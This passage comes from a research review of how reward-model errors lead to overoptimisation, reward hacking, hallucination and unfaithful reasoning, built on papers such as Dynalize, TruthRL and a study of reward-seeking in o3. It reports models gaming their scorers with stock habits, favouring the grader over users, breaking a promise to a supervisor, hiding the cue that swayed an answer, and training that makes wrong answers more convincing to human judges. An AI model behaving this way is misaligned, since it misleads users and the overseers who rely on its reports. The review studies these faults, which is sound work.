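A wrong score on an improbable response also does little, because $\pi(y)$ is close to zero. Shang and colleagues prove this too, but only for responses whose starting probability is below a limit that shrinks with training time. For feature vectors of length 1, each extra unit of training time divides that limit by about 22,000, so the theorem covers early training but guarantees very little about a long run.

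The more surprising results concern responses with middling scores. Suppose the policy answers the window-pane question like this, with feature vectors at right angles:

| Response | Starting probability | Reward | Advantage | Logit's rate of change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The true explanation | 2% | 1 | 1.09 | 0.022 |
| One common answer | 58% | 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.342 |
| Many other answers, all rare | 40% in total | −1 | −0.91 | About 0 for each |

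The true explanation has the highest advantage, but the common answer's logit grows about 16 times as fast. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, the true explanation becomes less likely at first, even though its logit is rising. As the policy concentrates on the common answer, the average reward approaches 0.5, that answer's advantage approaches zero, and training stalls.

If the common answer is the flowing-glass story, the error is harmful because the scorer gave a false but popular answer a middling score when it deserved −1. A ranking test would not detect it, because the scorer still ranked the true explanation first. If the scorer had ranked the story above the true explanation, the policy would have settled on the story permanently, which is the familiar case of reward hacking.

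Now suppose the common answer is a bare "no", which deserves 0.5, and the scorer wrongly gives it −1. Underrating this mediocre answer helps. The average reward drops to −0.96, the bare "no" has a slightly negative advantage, and the true explanation starts gaining probability at once. Shang and colleagues prove that if the best response starts with probability $p$, training on the correct rewards takes time at least on the order of $p^{-14/13}$, while training with the mediocre response underrated takes at most on the order of $1/p$. The guaranteed ratio between these times grows without limit as $p$ shrinks, but slowly. Ignoring constants, it is only about 2.9 when $p$ is one in a million.

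I wouldn't count on such errors to help in practice. A bare "no" and an explained "no" probably have similar features, so making one more likely also makes the other more likely. In that case, learning the mediocre answer helps the policy move toward the best response. Shang and colleagues show that underrating the mediocre answer can even keep the policy from ever reaching the best one.

They found a similar effect in practice, on tasks that code can check. Qwen3-1.7B had to satisfy two constraints at once, such as starting the response with a verb. When one constraint was much easier than the other, giving half a point for each could teach the model only the easier one, while rewarding only fully correct responses could teach it both. But in some cases partial credit worked where the all-or-nothing reward failed.

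### Counting only the errors that do harm

Ordinary ranking accuracy penalises all of these errors equally. Shang and colleagues propose a harm-aware accuracy that forgives a misranking if every rejected response scores below the policy's average. For a prompt $x$ with preferred response $y^+$ and rejected responses $y^-_1,\dots,y^-_K$, the reward model gets the point if

$$\max_k\, r(x,y^-_k) \;<\; \max\{\,r(x,y^+),\ \bar V(x)\,\},$$

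where $\bar V(x)$ is the average reward over responses sampled from the policy. The same reward model can therefore get different marks for different policies, as it should according to the theory.

The team trained four small language models from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families with each of 13 reward models. Another reward model, ArmoRM, served as the ground truth. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gains from training better than ordinary accuracy did, and choosing a reward model by it usually lost less of the possible gain. But the correlations with those gains stayed below 0.4, and some were negative. With 13 reward models, a correlation has to reach about 0.55 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so the evidence for any one language model is weak.

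A reward model that gives the best response a terrible score still gets credit under this measure as long as the rejected responses also score below average, even though this is the one case where, according to the theory, a low score does damage. A version that gave less weight to improbable responses didn't consistently help either. The choice of test data mattered more. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 items predicted the results much less well than accuracy on responses to the training prompts, which is consistent with the PPO runs by Malik and colleagues.

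### When the score rises and quality falls

A policy can keep raising its score long after its responses have stopped improving. This is called overoptimisation, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* gave it its standard form in 2022. The experiments used a "gold" reward model in place of human labellers. Other reward models learned from its labels, and the team then optimised against those proxies while tracking the gold score. For reinforcement learning, the gain in gold score followed

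$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}},$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the policy's divergence from its starting point and $a$ and $b$ depend on the proxy. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d^* = \exp(a/b - 1)$. The whole gain is gone at 2.7 times that distance, or 7.4 times the KL divergence. The proxy's score gives no warning when the policy passes the peak.

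DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it overoptimises too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality by win rates, with GPT-4 as the judge, and found that the same curve fitted well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. Smaller models, and models allowed to diverge less from the starting model, relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting the objective for length didn't prevent the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

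The 2022 work found no clean rule for how the amount of preference data affects the curve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. In their model, the true quality of each response is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. A developer has $M$ comparisons and a KL budget $K$, and a fraction $p$ of all responses are relevant to a given prompt. The gain over the starting policy can't exceed

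$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The second term arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses and provide no information about the others, and the best of $2M$ normal draws isn't very far above the average. If every response is relevant ($p = 1$), going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises this ceiling by only 37%. The formula also suggests a KL budget that grows with $\log M$, so ten times the data allows about 2.3 more units of KL divergence, or roughly ten times as many samples in best-of-N sampling.

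Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest proxy, the best gold score they could reach grew roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$ ($R^2$ = 0.992). Growth proportional to $\log M$ fitted almost as well (0.990) and growth proportional to $M$ fitted far worse (0.571), so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the square root. The rule still fitted well when 33.6% of the labels differed from the gold model's ranking.

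That was the mildest kind of noise, though. The team drew the noisy labels from the Bradley–Terry model, so the wrong ones fell mostly on pairs that the gold model scored almost equally. The team also used the gold score, which a developer doesn't have, to find the best stopping point for each proxy. All the tests picked or reweighted existing responses rather than training a policy.

The theorem limits the gain but doesn't explain the downturn. A proxy that equalled the expected true quality given the data would never cause one, because raising the proxy's average score would raise the average quality by the same amount. The downturn occurs only if the proxy systematically overrates some of the responses that training makes more common.

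Hong and colleagues trace part of this fragility to the Bradley–Terry loss, which keeps falling as the score gap in a training pair widens. The reward head's weights hardly grow during training, so the gap widens mainly through changes in the model's internal states, whose vector lengths become more uneven. To counter this, they add a penalty on the square of the average score in each training batch. A policy trained against an 8-billion-parameter reward model with this penalty wrote 40% shorter responses on AlpacaEval 2.0 and had a 7% higher win rate.

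The penalty does something useful, since the measured internal states did become more even, but it probably doesn't work the way they describe. They say it pulls each extreme score back in proportion to its size. But the penalty is the square of the batch average, which has the same gradient for every response in the batch, and scores of +20 and −20 cancel out.

### Penalising exploits as they appear

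*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, October 2026) shows overoptimisation in full training runs on open-ended tasks. The researchers trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps on two tasks, replying to patients as a counsellor and writing short stories. Each task had its own Bradley–Terry reward model, and an outside benchmark tracked quality.

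When the reward model alone supplied the reward, its score rose throughout training, while the benchmark scores rose and then fell. The policy had picked up habits that the reward model scored highly. The share of counselling replies beginning with "Okay" went from almost none to about 60%, and by the end nearly every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. These habits were rare at the start, when any error in scoring them would have counted as harmless under the theory by Shang and colleagues, but that had changed within 200 steps.

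The team's method, Dynalize, looks for such habits during training. Every five steps, a large language model (GLM 5.2) reads 32 recent responses with their scores and can write one new penalty for a bad habit that the reward model seems to encourage. A smaller model then checks every new response against the list, and the reward becomes

$$r_{\mathrm{RM}}(x,y) - 0.5\,n(x,y),$$

where $n(x,y)$ is the number of active penalties that the response triggers. The system drops a penalty once the sampled responses no longer trigger it.

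| Training | Counselling, best checkpoint | Counselling, step 200 | Stories, best checkpoint | Stories, step 200 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| With evolving penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

Even the final checkpoints trained with penalties beat the best checkpoints trained without them, so the method does more than early stopping could. GLM 5.2 wrote the penalties and graded the counselling benchmark, which could have biased the result, but the advantage was at least as large when Kimi-K3 did the grading. Performance still declines somewhat after its peak, even with penalties.

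Baldo and colleagues also tried the more obvious repair of retraining the reward model. They built about 15,000 new preference pairs in which the rejected response showed one of the discovered habits, and added them to the original 30,000 or so. The reward model's test accuracy barely changed, from 78.5% to 78.6%, and the next policy trained on its scores still exploited it, but mostly through different habits.

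The breakdown of the counselling scores is more informative than the total about whether bad rewards make models less truthful. Most of the damage was to style. Between the best checkpoint and the end of training with the reward model alone, the rating for natural, non-formulaic communication fell from 3.29 to 2.52, while the rating for clinical accuracy and competence fell only from 3.66 to 3.54.

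The method is also best suited to faults of style, because GLM 5.2 looks for patterns that recur across several responses. Anyone who reads enough responses can notice a repeated opening, but writing a penalty against the flowing-glass story requires knowing that the story is false. The method also can't penalize a habit until the habit has started to spread.

### When the policy aims at the grader

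In the cases so far, the policy drifts towards whatever happens to score well. It could also learn a model of the grader and use it to predict which responses will score well. During training, such a policy may behave exactly like one whose goal is to help the user, because both do what the grader rewards.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell the two apart. The team, from OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research, fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, OpenAI's automatic code grader rewards one harmless coding style and users prefer another. In the other copy's documents, the two styles are swapped. If each copy writes in the style that the grader rewards in its documents, the model is following the grader's preference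 over the users'. Other versions of the test replace the users' preference with that of OpenAI's leadership or, as a control, with a fictional EU law.

They applied this to four stages of a reinforcement learning run for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, before any safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, the model's choices at later stages favored the grader more, whichever party opposed it. In conflicts that didn't involve the grader, the model's preferences changed comparatively little. This shift toward the grader was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

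A second experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, which it needed to complete the task. A late-stage copy that had learned from documents that the grader rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, broke the promise 87% of the time. A late-stage copy that had learned the reverse broke it 9% of the time. For early-stage copies, the rates were 40% and 24%. The 87% is close to the late stage's rate before it read any documents, so the documents didn't create the dishonesty. Believing that the grader rewards honesty reduced it far more at the late stage than at the early one.

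The direction of the trend is better supported than the absolute level. The team tested the method on a model they had built to please users, and on three of four tests it still measured a slight lean towards the grader. This may be because the underlying model leaned that way from the start, but the result makes the method's zero point uncertain.

The grader in these documents runs code tests, so the experiment doesn't establish that training on a preference reward model has the same effect. If it does, some of the errors that Shang and colleagues class as benign would be less safe than they look. A wrong score on an improbable response is harmless only while the response stays improbable, and a policy that can infer what its scorer overrates doesn't have to find such a response by chance. Training on exploits may also strengthen a model's tendency to follow its grader's preferences. Højmark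 and colleagues tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to cheat on coding tasks. It shifted towards the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. The increase was smaller for a similar version of Kimi K2.5, from 2 points to 15.

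## From misranked answers to hallucination

Language models state falsehoods before they are trained on preferences, so misranked preference pairs can be only one of several causes. Measuring their contribution requires an experiment that corrects the misranked pairs and changes nothing else. Chaduvula and colleagues came close to this in January 2026 with F-DPO, a version of DPO that uses one factuality label per response.

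### Swapping the misordered pairs

A response has $h = 0$ if it is factual and $h = 1$ if it contains a hallucination, meaning a false or unsupported statement presented as fact. Every preference pair then belongs to one of four groups.

| Chosen response | Rejected response | What F-DPO does | Pairs in the final data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Factual | Factual | Trains as usual | 15,000 |
| Factual | Hallucinated | Adds a margin | 20,000 |
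| Hallucinated | Factual | Swaps the labels, then adds the margin | 0, after the swap |
| Hallucinated | Hallucinated | Trains as usual | 10,000 |

The third row is the failure case. If a prompt asks for the capital of Australia, a labeller might prefer a confident sentence about Sydney to the single word "Canberra", and plain DPO would then teach the policy to answer Sydney. To avoid this, F-DPO swaps the labels before training. It doesn't help with the last row, where both responses are flawed and training still makes one more likely than the other.

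The margin changes the loss to

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l) - \beta\lambda\,(h_l - h_w)\big)\big],$$

where $s_\theta$ is the usual DPO score, $h_w$ and $h_l$ are the labels of the chosen and rejected responses, and $\lambda$ is 100 in the main runs. After the swap, $h_l - h_w$ is 1 for pairs that set a factual response against a hallucinated one and 0 for all others.

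At $\beta = 0.1$ the margin is 10, so a pair's weight in training starts at 0.99995 instead of 0.5 and is still 0.9997 once the chosen response leads by 2. Training therefore continues at nearly full strength on these pairs, including any whose factuality labels are wrong.

The team started from the Skywork preference data, about 80,000 pairs, and had GPT-4o-mini label each response. It also had a language model rewrite correct answers to include two or three plausible errors, then balanced the mixture to get the 45,000 pairs above. After training seven open models, the team had GPT-4o-mini score their answers to held-out prompts on a scale from 0 to 10, and counted any answer below 5 as a hallucination. The table gives the hallucination rates in percent. The fourth column shows the results of swapping the misordered pairs but keeping the ordinary DPO loss, which the team tried on five of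 the seven models.

| Model | Before training | Plain DPO | Plain DPO, pairs swapped | F-DPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2 | 8.0 | 3.6 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4 | 30.2 | 28.0 | 8.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2 | 23.8 | 17.6 | 8.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 25.8 | 29.0 | 26.0 | 15.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 43.2 | 40.0 | – | 30.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.2 | 9.2 | 6.4 | 6.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 9.8 | 14.2 | – | 11.6 |

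Plain DPO raised the rate in five models and lowered it in two. Every rate is a multiple of 0.2%, which suggests a test of 500 prompts. At that size, only the increases for Qwen2-7B and Gemma 2 2B are more than twice their standard error. F-DPO produced a lower rate than plain DPO in all seven models, although the rate for Gemma 2 2B was still higher than before training.

The fourth column is the most useful for the causal claim, because the swap changes only which response counts as chosen. The swap lowered the rate in all five models, by 2.2 to 6.2 points. In the four models where plain DPO had raised the rate, the swap brought it back to within 0.2 points of its level before DPO. If both versions used the same pairs, misordered labels caused all of the increase in those four models.

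The margin seems to do even more. Used without the swap, it beat the swap without the margin in four of the five models. That looks odd at first, since the misordered pairs are still in the data. But for those pairs $h_l - h_w$ is −1, so the formula as printed adds 10 to the chosen response's lead, and the pair's weight falls to about 0.00005. The margin practically deletes them. (The paper's results for this version are identical for Qwen3-8B and Qwen2-7B, down to the win rate, so one of the two rows may be a copying error.)

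Leaving out the 10,000 pairs in which both responses were flawed had no consistent effect on the hallucination rate, which rose in three of five models (from 0.8% to 2.4% for Qwen2.5-14B) and fell in the other two.

### What the baseline saw and who graded it

Two things about the data are unclear, and both affect how much we can conclude from the result about ordinary preference training. The first is which data plain DPO was trained on. According to a caption in the paper, the baseline was trained on all 45,000 pairs. But the documentation for the project's code, Vector Institute's *Factual Preference Alignment*, describes the baseline as trained on "Skywork preferences", which could mean the original data without the synthetic falsehoods. If so, F-DPO's lead over plain DPO would combine the effects of the swap, the margin and thousands of extra pairs designed to teach factuality.

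It is also unclear how many of Skywork's own pairs were misordered, because Chaduvula and colleagues give counts only after the swap, when they had already rebalanced the groups. The documentation also lists "synthetic hallucination inversion pairs", which may be pairs with the invented falsehood in the chosen position. If the baseline trained on those, some of the misrankings that hurt it were added deliberately. The experiment would still show that misordered pairs cause hallucination, but not that ordinary datasets contain enough of them to have this effect.

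GPT-4o-mini also labelled the training data as well as grading the results, and Mask-DPO has the same problem with its own annotator. If GPT-4o-mini wrongly labels the claim that glass flows as true, F-DPO reverses correctly ordered pairs about window panes, and the policy gets a better factuality score for repeating the error. The team reports a correlation of 0.8 between GPT-4o-mini's assessments and human ones on a sample of outputs. That is decent agreement, but a sample of all outputs is a weak check on the specific claims GPT-4o-mini gets wrong.

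The labels also cover more than false statements, because the labelling prompt tells GPT-4o-mini to flag anything "vague, incomplete, unsupported, or unverifiable". An honest "I don't know" could easily get the same label as an invented answer.

The final scores have a similar problem. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a role-play about breaking an agency's encryption. The model trained with plain DPO complies and gets 1 out of 10 for factuality, while the F-DPO model declines and gets 9. The rationale for the low score is about illegal and unethical actions. So part of the measured drop in hallucination may come from more refusals.

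This might help explain why Qwen3-8B's hallucination rate before training was 42.4% on the held-out prompts but only 1.7% on the ordinary chat prompts in AlpacaEval. On AlpacaEval, plain DPO raised the rate in six of the seven models, most clearly in Llama 3.2 1B, from 11.0% to 15.0%. F-DPO again beat plain DPO in every model except Qwen3-8B, the model the paper highlights. Its rate rose from 1.7% before training to 3.0% after F-DPO.

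TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, avoids the shared grader because it has fixed reference answers. On its multiple-choice version, Qwen2.5-14B picked the single correct option 50.0% of the time before training, 47.2% after plain DPO and 58.5% after F-DPO. The drop is within the noise for 500 questions, but the gain isn't. The gain comes from only one model, but it is the best evidence that F-DPO taught something about truth rather than about which answers GPT-4o-mini rates highly.

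### A policy that confuses fluency with accuracy

Correcting the order of a pair fixes the scorer's mistake, but a policy might still learn the wrong behavior from a scorer that ranks well. In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) argues on philosophical grounds that RLHF makes models indifferent to truth by rewarding the appearance of knowledge. In *Epistemic Traps*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) formalize a related idea, using an economic theory of agents who learn with a wrong picture of the world.

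In their model, the policy can give a fluent false answer or a plainer true one. The false answer earns a reward of 1 with probability $p_F$ and the true answer with probability $p_T$; otherwise the reward is 0. The policy isn't given these probabilities, and it can't estimate them separately because it treats fluency and accuracy as opposite ends of one scale. If it estimates that the false answer earns a 1 with probability $\theta$, its estimate for the true answer must be $1 - \theta$.

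Suppose the policy has been giving the false answer a fraction $f$ of the time. The belief that best fits its experience is

$$\theta^* = f\,p_F + (1-f)(1-p_T),$$

and it goes on to give the false answer if $\theta^*$ is above one half.

If $p_T = 0.8$ and $p_F = 0.6$, the scorer favours the true answer, and a policy that estimated the two probabilities separately would learn to give it. But if the confused policy starts out giving the false answer 80% of the time, $\theta^*$ is 0.52, so it learns that fluency is rewarded and keeps giving the false answer. If it starts out giving the false answer less than 75% of the time, it settles on the true one. The true answer is the only stable outcome when $p_T > 0.5 > p_F$. If both probabilities are below 0.5, the policy can switch between the two answers forever, because whichever one it is giving seems to fail.

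In this account, hallucination can persist without any misranking. Ranking the true answer first, as repairs like F-DPO try to do, would then not be enough. However, the result depends heavily on the policy's single scale, which is harmless when the reward comes from comparing the two answers with each other. In that case one answer wins exactly when the other loses, so $p_F + p_T = 1$, the policy's assumption is correct, and the problem disappears. Both answers can win more than half the time only if the scorer compares them with something else, such as the fixed reference response in one of NVIDIA's recent methods.

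PPO and GRPO also don't work like the learner in the model. They compare each reward with an average, so if there are only two possible answers, a true one rewarded 80% of the time steadily gains on a false one rewarded 60% of the time. The true answer may gain slowly if the policy rarely writes it, as in the theory by Shang and colleagues, but the false answer doesn't become stable.

Xu and colleagues tested their predictions on six models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5 Nano, without changing any weights. The models repeatedly chose between agreeing with a user's factual error and correcting it, and saw the rewards for their last ten choices in the prompt. Their behaviour broadly matched the predictions. Models reliably corrected the user when corrections were usually rewarded and agreement usually wasn't. They often got stuck on agreement when both were usually rewarded, and they switched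 most often when neither was.

A much simpler habit, repeating whatever was just rewarded and switching after a failure, would produce nearly the same pattern. The experiment also tested agreement rather than fluency. The paper extends the result to hallucination because the equations are the same, but nobody has tested this hypothesis in training.

### Guessing pays even when the scorer is right

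*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers the main rival explanation, tracing hallucination to the statistics of pretraining and to grading that rewards guesses. This explanation requires neither a bad ranking nor a confused policy. Some facts, such as a stranger's birthday, follow no pattern, and a model that has rarely or never seen such a fact can only produce something plausible. Training could teach it to admit that it doesn't know, but not if the admission scores the same as a wrong answer.

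*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested the second half of this argument directly by training models with GRPO on factual questions under two rewards. The two-way reward gives +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. The three-way reward differs only in giving 0 for "I don't know".

If the model has a chance $p$ of being right, the average reward for answering is $2p - 1$ under both schemes. Abstaining gets −1 under the two-way reward, so a guess with any chance of being right does better on average. The three-way reward gives 0 for abstaining, so answering is better only if $p$ is above one half.

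The same thing happens inside a GRPO group. Suppose four attempts at a question give one correct answer, two false ones and one "I don't know". The two-way rewards average −0.5, and training penalizes the abstention as much as the false answers. The three-way rewards average −0.25, so the abstention scores above average and training makes it more likely.

The table shows how this affected Llama 3.1 8B when it answered from memory. The figures are percentages averaged over four sets of questions, and the last column is what remains after subtracting correct and false answers.

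| Training | Correct | False | Abstained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 24.8 | 75.2 | 0.0 |
| RLHF | 20.7 | 57.8 | 21.5 |
| Two-way reward | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0.0 |
| Three-way reward | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 |

The two-way reward always scores a correct answer above a false one unless the verifier makes a mistake, so it is close to perfect by the usual standard of ranking accuracy. Training on it still raised the rate of false answers by 10 percentage points, because the model stopped abstaining. Of the answers the model attempted, 37.7% were correct before training and 36.7% were correct after. After training with the three-way reward, 60% were correct.

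The second row may be the hardest to explain by misranking. Fine-tuning used no comparisons and no scorer, and every answer the model learned to imitate was correct, yet false answers rose by 22 points. A plausible reason is that many of the training answers stated facts the model didn't know, so it learned to answer confidently whether or not it knew the answer.

The effects were smaller when the models could read retrieved documents. With documents, the two-way reward lowered Llama's rate of false answers from 54.1% to 47.7%, because Llama could find many more of the answers. The same reward raised Qwen2.5-7B's rate both with and without documents. The RLHF baseline changed the rate by less than 5 points in every case, raising it without documents and lowering it with them.

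Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining. If that reward is $a$, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when $p > (1+a)/2$. These results are for Llama with retrieved documents on CRAG, the question set it was trained on. The first row shows results for the two-way reward.

| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Correct (%) | False (%) | Abstained (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
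| −1 | 0% | 60.3 | 39.5 | 0.2 |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 |

False answers fall at every step, as the guessing account predicts. Going from −1 to 0 halves them and lowers correct answers by fewer than 4 points. The team prefers the neutral reward because it has the highest truthfulness score, but that score is the share of correct answers minus the share of false ones, which equals the average neutral reward. A developer more concerned about false answers would choose the last row.

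Reward models are still partly at fault. The two-way reward gives an honest "I don't know" the same score as an invented answer, which is a scoring error to anyone who thinks the honest response is better. The learned reward models that Fein and colleagues tested go further and give hedged answers lower scores even when they are correct. A benchmark where every response contains a definite answer can't detect either fault, because it includes no abstentions to rank.

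### Shortcuts learned in pretraining

Some hallucinations seem to come from strong associations in pretraining text rather than from ignorance or guessing. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, describe a question where the model has to choose between Albert Einstein and Enrico Fermi. The description fits both men, but then adds that the person did not formulate special relativity. A model may still pick Einstein, because pretraining text associates him so closely with relativity that the "not" has little effect.

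The team built 2,925 questions of this kind about pairs of similar scientists. Without access to search, eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models got between 2.5% and 37.2% of the questions wrong. In many of these cases, the model answered correctly when asked about the relevant facts one at a time. Giving models credit for abstaining might not help much here, since a model that follows a strong association will probably assign its answer high confidence.

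A second set of 500 questions tests everyday choices, such as whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Error rates ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek.

Hu and colleagues explain these errors with a theorem. Roughly, it states that the odds of the shortcut answer over the correct one are at least the ratio of how often the two associations appeared in pretraining. But the proof assumes that the prompt doesn't change the relative weight of the two associations, even though the prompt contains the decisive fact. The theorem therefore shows that a model will rely on pretraining frequency if it ignores that fact, but doesn't explain why the model ignores it.

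The error rates also don't show where the shortcuts come from. All of these models had gone through both pretraining and post-training, and a reward model that scores the familiar name higher could strengthen the same association.

### Telling the causes apart

The swap in F-DPO and the abstention credit in TruthRL both reduced hallucination, so each account has some experimental support. The swap lowered hallucination by 2 to 6 points, while replacing the two-way reward with the three-way one lowered it by 29 to 58 points, depending on the model and whether it had documents. These numbers aren't directly comparable, because the F-DPO figures come from chat answers graded for serious errors and the TruthRL figures come from short factual questions that invite abstention.

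The two causes should also leave different traces in individual answers. If misranking is responsible, the scorer should rate the new false claims above the truth, and the policy should repeat them consistently. The flowing-glass story is a good candidate for such a claim. If guessing is responsible, the new false answers should appear on questions where the starting model abstained or gave a different answer each time, such as several dates for the same obscure birthday.

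Checking this requires little more than sampling answers repeatedly before and after training. Wei and colleagues already drew 256 answers to each training question to find the questions their model never got right. Scoring those same samples with a reward model would show whether the falsehoods that become more common after RLHF are the ones the reward model overrates.

Testing for pretraining shortcuts requires a different comparison, between a model that has only been pretrained and its post-trained versions. If an error is equally common in all of them, preference data can't have caused it. The "before training" column for F-DPO doesn't provide this comparison, because all seven models had already been tuned to follow instructions, and their developers may well have used preference data with the same faults.

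The most direct experiment would vary both suspected causes, misranking and guessing. Every run would use the same pretrained model and questions, with the preference pairs either left in their original order or corrected by people with access to references. Half of the runs would also include honest abstentions, ranked above false answers and below true ones. If misranking causes most of the new falsehoods, correcting the order should remove most of them even without abstentions in the data. If guessing is the main cause, a model trained on corrected pairs without abstentions should still invent facts such as birthdays as often as one trained on the original pairs.

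## From misranked answers to faulty reasoning

Scoring errors can also teach a model to reason badly. A learned scorer may rank a well-written but invalid argument above a valid one, the same kind of misranking that contributes to hallucination. An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, so it gives full credit to a right answer even if the steps leading to it were wrong. This second problem can occur even when nothing is misjudged, since code that correctly compares the answer with a stored one can still reinforce bad logic.

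### Two errors that cancel

Suppose the policy has to work out 10 − (4 − 7), which is 13.

| Solution | Outcome reward | Valid steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 − 7 = −3, and 10 − (−3) = 13 | 1 | 2 of 2 |
| 4 − 7 = 3, and a minus before a bracket means add, so 10 + 3 = 13 | 1 | 0 of 2 |
| 4 − 7 = −3, and 10 − (−3) = 7 | 0 | 1 of 2 |

The solution in the middle row drops a minus sign and then adds where it should subtract, so it reaches the right answer. Since GRPO normally gives every step of a response the same credit, training makes "4 − 7 = 3" more likely and the valid first step in the bottom row less likely.

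On 10 − (7 − 4), the same faulty method gives 13 again, but the correct answer is 7. The method works only when the smaller number comes first in the bracket, which is half the time if the problems are varied. Whether training keeps reinforcing it depends on how well the policy's other methods do. Suppose the policy uses the sound method in 10% of attempts, the faulty one in 30%, and methods that always fail in the rest. Its average reward is 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the sound method has an advantage of 0.75 and the faulty one has 0.25. In the simplified theory by Shang and colleagues, the push on each method is its probability times its advantage, or 0.075 for both. Training therefore strengthens them equally at first, and it starts to weaken the faulty method only when the average reward passes 0.5.

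Varied problems should therefore eventually remove lucky methods, as long as the policy gets good enough. On very hard problems, the average reward may stay low, so a method that works only occasionally keeps getting credit. A faulty method also survives if its errors cancel in every training problem, because it then gets the same outcome reward as a sound one. Lucky answers are more likely when a question has few possible answers. For example, a policy that answers the window-pane question with "No, because glass shrinks as it ages" gets the full reward because "no" is correct.

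### Answers that hide what influenced them

A learned scorer reads the whole response, so it can favour one argument over another even when both end in the same answer. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, tested how faithfully models explain their answers to multiple-choice questions. They added a cue to each prompt, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B, and kept the cases where the cue changed the model's answer. They counted an explanation as faithful if it cited the cue as an influence. With the professor cue, 59% of DeepSeek-R1's explanations were faithful, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which has the same base model but no comparable training in reasoning.

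One possible reason is that reward models give lower scores to responses with such admissions. To test this, the researchers resampled three reasoning models until they had a faithful and an unfaithful response to the same question with the same final answer. They didn't have access to the developers' real reward models, so they used GPT-4o instead to score each response separately from 0 to 10 for how well it followed instructions. Excluding ties, the unfaithful response scored higher 63% to 71% of the time, with Gemini's responses at the low end and Qwen's at the high end.

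One of their questions asks which culture, once known as the temple-mound builders, lived mainly on maize and squash. The right answer is Mississippian, but the professor supposedly chose Hohokam. A faithful response notes that Mississippian fits best and then defers to the professor. An unfaithful one asserts that the Hohokam built temple mounds. Both give the wrong answer, but the second also supports it with an invented fact, and a scorer with GPT-4o's tendencies would usually give the second a higher score.

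GPT-4o may have favoured shorter responses. A rule that always picks the shorter response chose the unfaithful one 69% of the time for Gemini, 73% for DeepSeek and 82% for Qwen. For Gemini and Qwen, the rule chose the unfaithful response more often than GPT-4o did. The policy would learn to leave out the admission either way, but the experiment can't establish that GPT-4o penalises honesty as such. The size of the effect is also uncertain. The breakdown by type of cue gives figures from 65% to 100%, with margins of error of up to 39 points, and these are hard to reconcile with the lower overall rates.

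An outcome reward would give both responses the same score, so it doesn't encourage a model to hide the cue. Chua and Evans suggest this as one reason why R1 admits the cue more often. Because an outcome reward doesn't check the steps, it misses errors like "4 − 7 = 3", but it also gives a model no reason to make its reasoning look better than it is.

### Making wrong answers convincing

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tried to measure the effect of such pressure on people. They used PPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to answer questions about long stories from the QuALITY dataset by picking one of two answers and arguing for it. One reward model was trained on Chatbot Arena preferences, and another on human verdicts on arguments about these stories. They also trained a coding model, rewarding it if its program passed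 the problem's two easiest tests.

The researchers then hired 35 people to judge the story answers and 10 students to judge the programs. The first group had the story and three minutes for each answer, and the students had ten minutes for each program. The last column of the table covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Rise in human approval (points) | Human verdicts that were wrong (%) | Wrong outputs that people accepted (%) |
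| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stories, Chatbot Arena reward model | 9.4 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
| Stories, specialised reward model | 6.0 | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 | 31.3 → 45.7 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

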